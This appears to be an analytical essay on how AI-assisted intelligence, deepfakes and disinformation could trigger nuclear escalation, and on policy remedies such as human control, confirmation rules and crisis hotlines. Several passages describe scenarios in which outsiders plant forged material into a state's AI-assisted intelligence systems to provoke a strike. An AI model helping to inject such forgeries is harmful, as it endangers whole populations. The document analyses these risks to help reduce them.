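Russia had an obvious interest in the dirty bomb story, while the error about the ship was unintentional. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a different danger, in which an outsider tricks two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. Strategists call this catalytic nuclear war. During the Cold War, they worried mainly that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. That never happened, but Johnson thinks AI makes catalytic war more plausible because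 an outsider who can manipulate information could cause one without having nuclear weapons.

Johnson illustrates the idea with fictional scenarios. In one, a group uses manipulated data or floods of social media posts to deceive two rival states into blaming each other. One state becomes convinced that an attack is coming and strikes first, which its rival sees as unprovoked aggression. In another, an outsider floods social media and open-source mapping sites with false satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The rival state cannot verify the images, but its military command presses for action, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

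In the scenario closest to the ship case, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake video of another country's commanders plotting a surprise attack. The hackers leak it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of the supposed target, and that country strikes first. The country shown in the video then fears that the next strike will destroy its leadership, so it escalates quickly.

Some of these steps have happened before. A third party wrote the false story that provoked Pakistan's defence minister in 2016, the example Johnson opens with. The ship case shows that an AI-assisted intelligence system can turn a falsehood into a report that commanders accept. But nobody has seen an outsider get a forgery into such a system and steer a government into an attack. Because the chatbot used open-source information and anyone can publish on the open web, an outsider might get a forgery in that way,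 but there is no sign that a planted page caused the error about the ship.

Johnson also says a plot could fail if software that detects AI-made content exposed it early, or if the state with the missile launchers reassured its rival through diplomatic channels. The Gerasimov–Milley call suggests that such channels can work even between governments that distrust each other, but they need time, and the rival has to believe the reassurance.

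### Classified sensors and independent sources

One objection to both Lin and Johnson is that governments do not depend on what they see online. They can check claims against spy satellites, radar, intercepted communications and informants. Events in October 2022 supported this objection, as the United States had its own information about Ukraine and could call the Russian claim false within a day.

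The ship case only partly supports the reply. A second look at the underlying intelligence exposed the error before anyone boarded, but after aircraft had taken off. Secret sources offer little protection if nobody checks a report against them before the military acts on it. Nor did classified intelligence prevent the error, because the chatbot had used some to reach its conclusion.

Having several sources also helps less when the same tool interprets them all. Suppose two analysts each mistake harmless cargo for weapons parts once in a hundred cases. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about the same ship only once in ten thousand cases. But if both accept the answer of a single chatbot with the same error rate, they will both be wrong once in a hundred cases, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and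 Nuclear Command and Control* warns of a related problem, that AI throughout nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events.

In one respect the ship case is a harsh test of the reply, because satellites cannot show what is in a ship's hold. A false report of a missile attack would have to match the readings of satellites and radars built to detect one. Sensors are less helpful for judging what an adversary intends. They can show that missile launchers have moved but not why, and they may not be able to disprove a fake recording of generals plotting in private.

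The officials who checked the cargo could postpone the boarding, but leaders who think missiles are approaching cannot delay the attack. AI Frontiers says leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify such an attack and weigh a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under ten minutes. Even a government with excellent sources might not have time for the kind of second check that stopped the operation in the Middle East.

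### When the information is true

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Lin (2026) cite the ship case as an example of false machine output, but argue that accurate information can also lead to disaster. Better verification would therefore not remove the danger they describe. In their view, AI only has to put more pressure on people whose judgement is already poor about events on the scale of nuclear war, and need not launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

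Their main example of poor judgement is psychic numbing, the failure of human feeling to keep pace with the number of people suffering. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Among respondents told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to fighting on. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

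The researchers then showed respondents both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one of the two nuclear strikes rose to 40 percent, because the smaller one now looked moderate. Every respondent had the casualty estimates, so correcting false information would not have changed the result. How the information is presented may matter more, and the research on vivid details that Kwong described at Oxford also suggests this.

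Slovic and Lin connect this to AI through a hypothetical military exercise in which an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. The official who receives the warning is worried and unsure, and suspects that the adversary may be preparing to act. Fact-checking cannot help, because the warning is accurate.

The survey supports the claim about human judgement better than the claim about AI. Its respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, and no AI system briefed them. An official in 1962 could have misread the same launchers in an aerial photograph, without AI. AI makes the problem worse if it sends officials more such warnings than they can put in context. Measuring that effect would require an experiment in which experienced officials handle the same crisis with and without AI.

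## Proposals to reduce the danger

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jamie Kwong, speaking on a panel in London just afterwards, suggested that China, which was then chairing the P5 process, could bring a similar statement to all five members and present the result as a win. According to the Chatham House transcript, she thought the five could then take the statement to the treaty's next meetings.

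Kwong's reasons for favouring a joint statement on AI had more to do with the NPT than with AI. Under the treaty, most members give up nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to work towards disarmament. Kwong told the audience that many states without nuclear weapons think the five have not kept that promise, and that these divisions will probably get worse if a full arms race develops. Many governments wanted measures to reduce nuclear risks, but the five "arguably haven't been showing up". A joint statement on AI would at least give them a measure to point to. She was not especially hopeful about wider cooperation, because Russia and, increasingly, China no longer keep nuclear diplomacy separate from their other disputes.

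No joint statement seems to have followed. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), all five states have made some commitment to human control, and the United States, Russia and France each referred to the principle in their reports to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no joint statement by the five and finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. In September 2026, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* still urged them to make a formal commitment.

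The five would also have to agree on wording. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. A text that all five could sign might therefore be no more detailed than the Biden–Xi sentence. India and Pakistan are not among the five, though both have made similar pledges.

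Kwong's proposal concerns who decides on a launch. She did not offer it as a remedy for disinformation, and a leader who acted on a forgery would still meet its requirement of human control. The Western wording from 2022 is slightly more useful against disinformation, because "informing" a decision could include collecting and assessing intelligence. Getting that word into a joint statement would matter more for this problem than adding signatures to the Biden–Xi text.

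### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The US Department of Defense adopted a definition in 2012 under which a weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must select the target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, but the weapon can begin one without that person's approval. Both terms describe control over the weapon, but a person with full control can still be wrong about what the enemy is doing.

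In 1983 a Soviet early warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, judged the alarm false. His decision supports keeping people in the loop, but he helped because he doubted the system's warning. American officers were also in the loop in 2026, when they believed a faulty report and prepared to board a Chinese ship.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear war, examined this weakness in a study of commercial technology, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists and concluded that a human in the loop is necessary but may not be enough. The interviewees included Herbert Lin and James Acton, who co-directs Kwong's programme at Carnegie, but not Kwong.

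Several interviewees worried that an adversary could corrupt the information reaching a US president, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". False reports might provoke a mistaken nuclear retaliation, or make the president doubt a genuine warning or the readiness and loyalty of American forces. One interviewee described deepfakes of trusted people reaching a leader through unsecured media. Another feared that language models would write briefings so polished that the president would assume the staff had already thought hard about them.

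The study also describes a less obvious target, the thousands of people who operate and support nuclear forces. Advertisers already use personal data to tailor messages to individuals, and an adversary could use AI to do the same to many of these people through their personal phones and social media accounts. Because only the recipients would see the messages, their commanders might not notice the campaign. The adversary could try to distract or blackmail people as well as deceive them.

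These are informed fears, and the study did not test whether any such campaign would work. Shaw and colleagues also say their account does not represent a consensus among the people they interviewed.

They recommend that Congress create a commission on nuclear security and new technology, instructed to examine the weaknesses of people and networks. It would be modeled on an earlier commission on AI, whose 2021 report called for the human-in-the-loop policy that the United States adopted in 2022. They also want new government units to bring commercial technology into nuclear security faster. Neither recommendation would itself stop a false report from reaching a president. The earlier commission's record suggests that such a body can change policy, but the human-in-the-loop policy was a single principle, and protecting everything a president sees and hears is a much larger job.

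### Keeping AI out of early warning

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) that AI should not be used in nuclear early warning or in the command of nuclear weapons. Dumbacher would still let the military use it for cybersecurity, office work and simple tasks such as switching on backup power.

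Her main reason is the shortage of data. Nobody has launched a nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to train a warning system on missile tests, space tracking and invented examples. The system might then hallucinate an attack, and officials could not see why. A ban would prevent such an error from leading to war. It would also remove one way for false material to enter official assessments, the danger in Lin's scenario of contaminated intelligence.

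Restricting AI in warning systems could mean giving up more accurate warnings. NTI's interviewees often mentioned that AI might improve accuracy, since software can combine readings from many more sensors than a human team can. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. Shaw and colleagues suggest guarding against hallucinations by having several different models vote on whether an attack is under way, but models trained on the same simulated attacks could all raise the same false alarm.

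Engineers can partly test these claims. They could run a system on years of ordinary sensor data, in which any alarm would be false, and count the alarms. The test would not show how the system would perform during a real attack, or in a crisis when both sides were moving forces in unusual ways. Since a false alarm would do the most harm in a crisis, Dumbacher has the stronger case on the warning itself.

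Her ban would not have prevented the report on the Chinese ship, which came from ordinary intelligence work. She proposes that agencies doing such work keep better track of where AI-derived information comes from and tell policymakers when material is synthetic or altered. The US agency that analyses satellite images already attaches a notice to machine-generated intelligence. She would also train officials to be more sceptical and allow only verified data into critical national security conference calls. These measures are cheap compared with new warning systems. But a notice does no good if an analyst leaves it off or a commander ignores it, and in a missile alert there may be no time to verify the data before the call.

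### Labels, detectors and institutions

Labels on AI-made images and videos are aimed mainly at the public. If people know a video of a burning airbase is synthetic, they have less reason to demand revenge. Dumbacher supports work on labelling and on slowing the spread of fakes, but acknowledges that open media are hard to police.

One proposal is to require labels on deepfakes, but a forger who wants to start a war will not add one. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of deepfakes, though a contributor to the LSE International Development blog (2025) describes the rules as narrow and weakly enforced. Labels could also do harm if people assumed that anything unlabeled was genuine. An alternative is to attach a digital record of origin to authentic recordings. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects that such a record is useless if people ignore it or distrust whoever certified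 it. In a crisis between two hostile states, each public would have reason to distrust the other government's certificate.

Detection software does not need the forger's cooperation, but it misses some fakes and flags some genuine recordings. Suppose a tool catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings, and 1 percent of the recordings reaching a military watch centre are fake. Out of 10,000 recordings, the tool would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so only about 16 percent of the flagged recordings would be fake. Officers could still use it to decide what to check first, but if they discarded everything it flagged, they might discard a real warning.

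Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Shaw and colleagues discuss, expects that putting false data into an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it.

Gavin Wilde, a former Carnegie fellow, argues for institutional safeguards against deepfakes rather than digital ones. He discusses the case with Justin Sherman in a Lawfare podcast episode, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), where they also cover the long history of fakery in recorded media and what role, if any, deepfakes played in the 2024 elections.

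Wilde writes about deepfakes in general, but the approach is easy to apply to a nuclear crisis. A military could, for example, forbid its officers to act on a recording of a foreign general until a separate source had confirmed it. Such a rule would work as well against a perfect fake as against a crude one, because nobody would judge the recording by its appearance. It would protect leaders and intelligence staff more than the public. It would also require trained people and cause some delay, including in acting on recordings that turned out to be real.

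An institution can protect a leader only if the leader listens to it. Dumbacher notes that President Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes from his phone, and she thinks policymakers may believe what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment. According to the commentary in Tech Policy Press, the institutions people rely on to establish facts are also losing their authority. Even so, a confirmation rule seems a better safeguard for military staff than detection software alone, because better forgeries would not make the rule obsolete.

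### More time to decide

According to the Arms Control Association, a leader may have minutes to decide under launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles before incoming ones land, but days or weeks in other situations. A forgery that specialists could expose in two hours is much more dangerous when a leader has only minutes than in a slow confrontation.

A US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Dumbacher suggests that the law might require a president to confer with congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first, or set aside time for intelligence professionals to check the information behind a decision. The consultation rule covers only first strikes, and a president who wrongly believed that enemy missiles were on their way would think of the order as retaliation. A period for checking would help in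 that case if it also applied to retaliation.

Kimball would go further by moving the nuclear powers away from plans for prompt retaliation altogether. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would not stop a person from giving an order because of false information. Delaying retaliation would help against false information from any source, whether a deepfake, an AI hallucination or a foreign minister's lie.

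If a country delays its response, its missiles in fixed silos might not survive a real attack. Dumbacher thinks the United States can accept this risk because enough of its other nuclear forces would survive to retaliate, so accuracy should come before speed. US policy already allows a president to wait until after an enemy weapon has struck, but a leader may still feel pressure to respond sooner. Some of NTI's interviewees also fear that cyberattacks, drones and more accurate conventional missiles will make nuclear forces easier to destroy, which would make waiting riskier. A state with a small or vulnerable arsenal would find it harder to accept delay than the United States would.

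### Channels between governments

A direct line lets one government ask another whether a threatening message or troop movement is what it appears to be. This remedy addresses confused signals most directly, and it costs little compared with the $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion that the United States expects to spend on replacing its nuclear forces. Shaw and colleagues want governments to give crisis channels the same priority and investment as the weapons. Dumbacher noted in December 2025 that Washington had a hotline to Moscow but none to Beijing.

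Communication channels fail if nobody answers or if the two sides have not agreed what to use them for. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in May 2025 but no arrangement for checking suspected fakes. A channel can also carry lies, as when Russia's defence minister telephoned his Western counterparts with claims about a Ukrainian "dirty bomb".

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China line for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. It said the two sides had agreed to use this term. China's State Council confirmed both plans but called the technology "AI", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

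The line's purpose is a more serious uncertainty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would tell the other. Officials might treat a deepfake of a Chinese general as an AI incident, or they might reserve the line for cyberattacks and runaway software. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argued that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. Regular contact would also let officials agree in advance on how to query a suspicious recording.

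Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The report is based on Bessent's spoken account and quotes no written text. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

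As Bessent described it, the agreement covers far more than the Biden–Xi statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. It may also require less, because a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. People were involved at every stage of the American operation against the Chinese ship, so it would have complied. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, treats even the earlier nuclear agreement as a starting point. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could clarify the new commitment and the purpose of the incident line.
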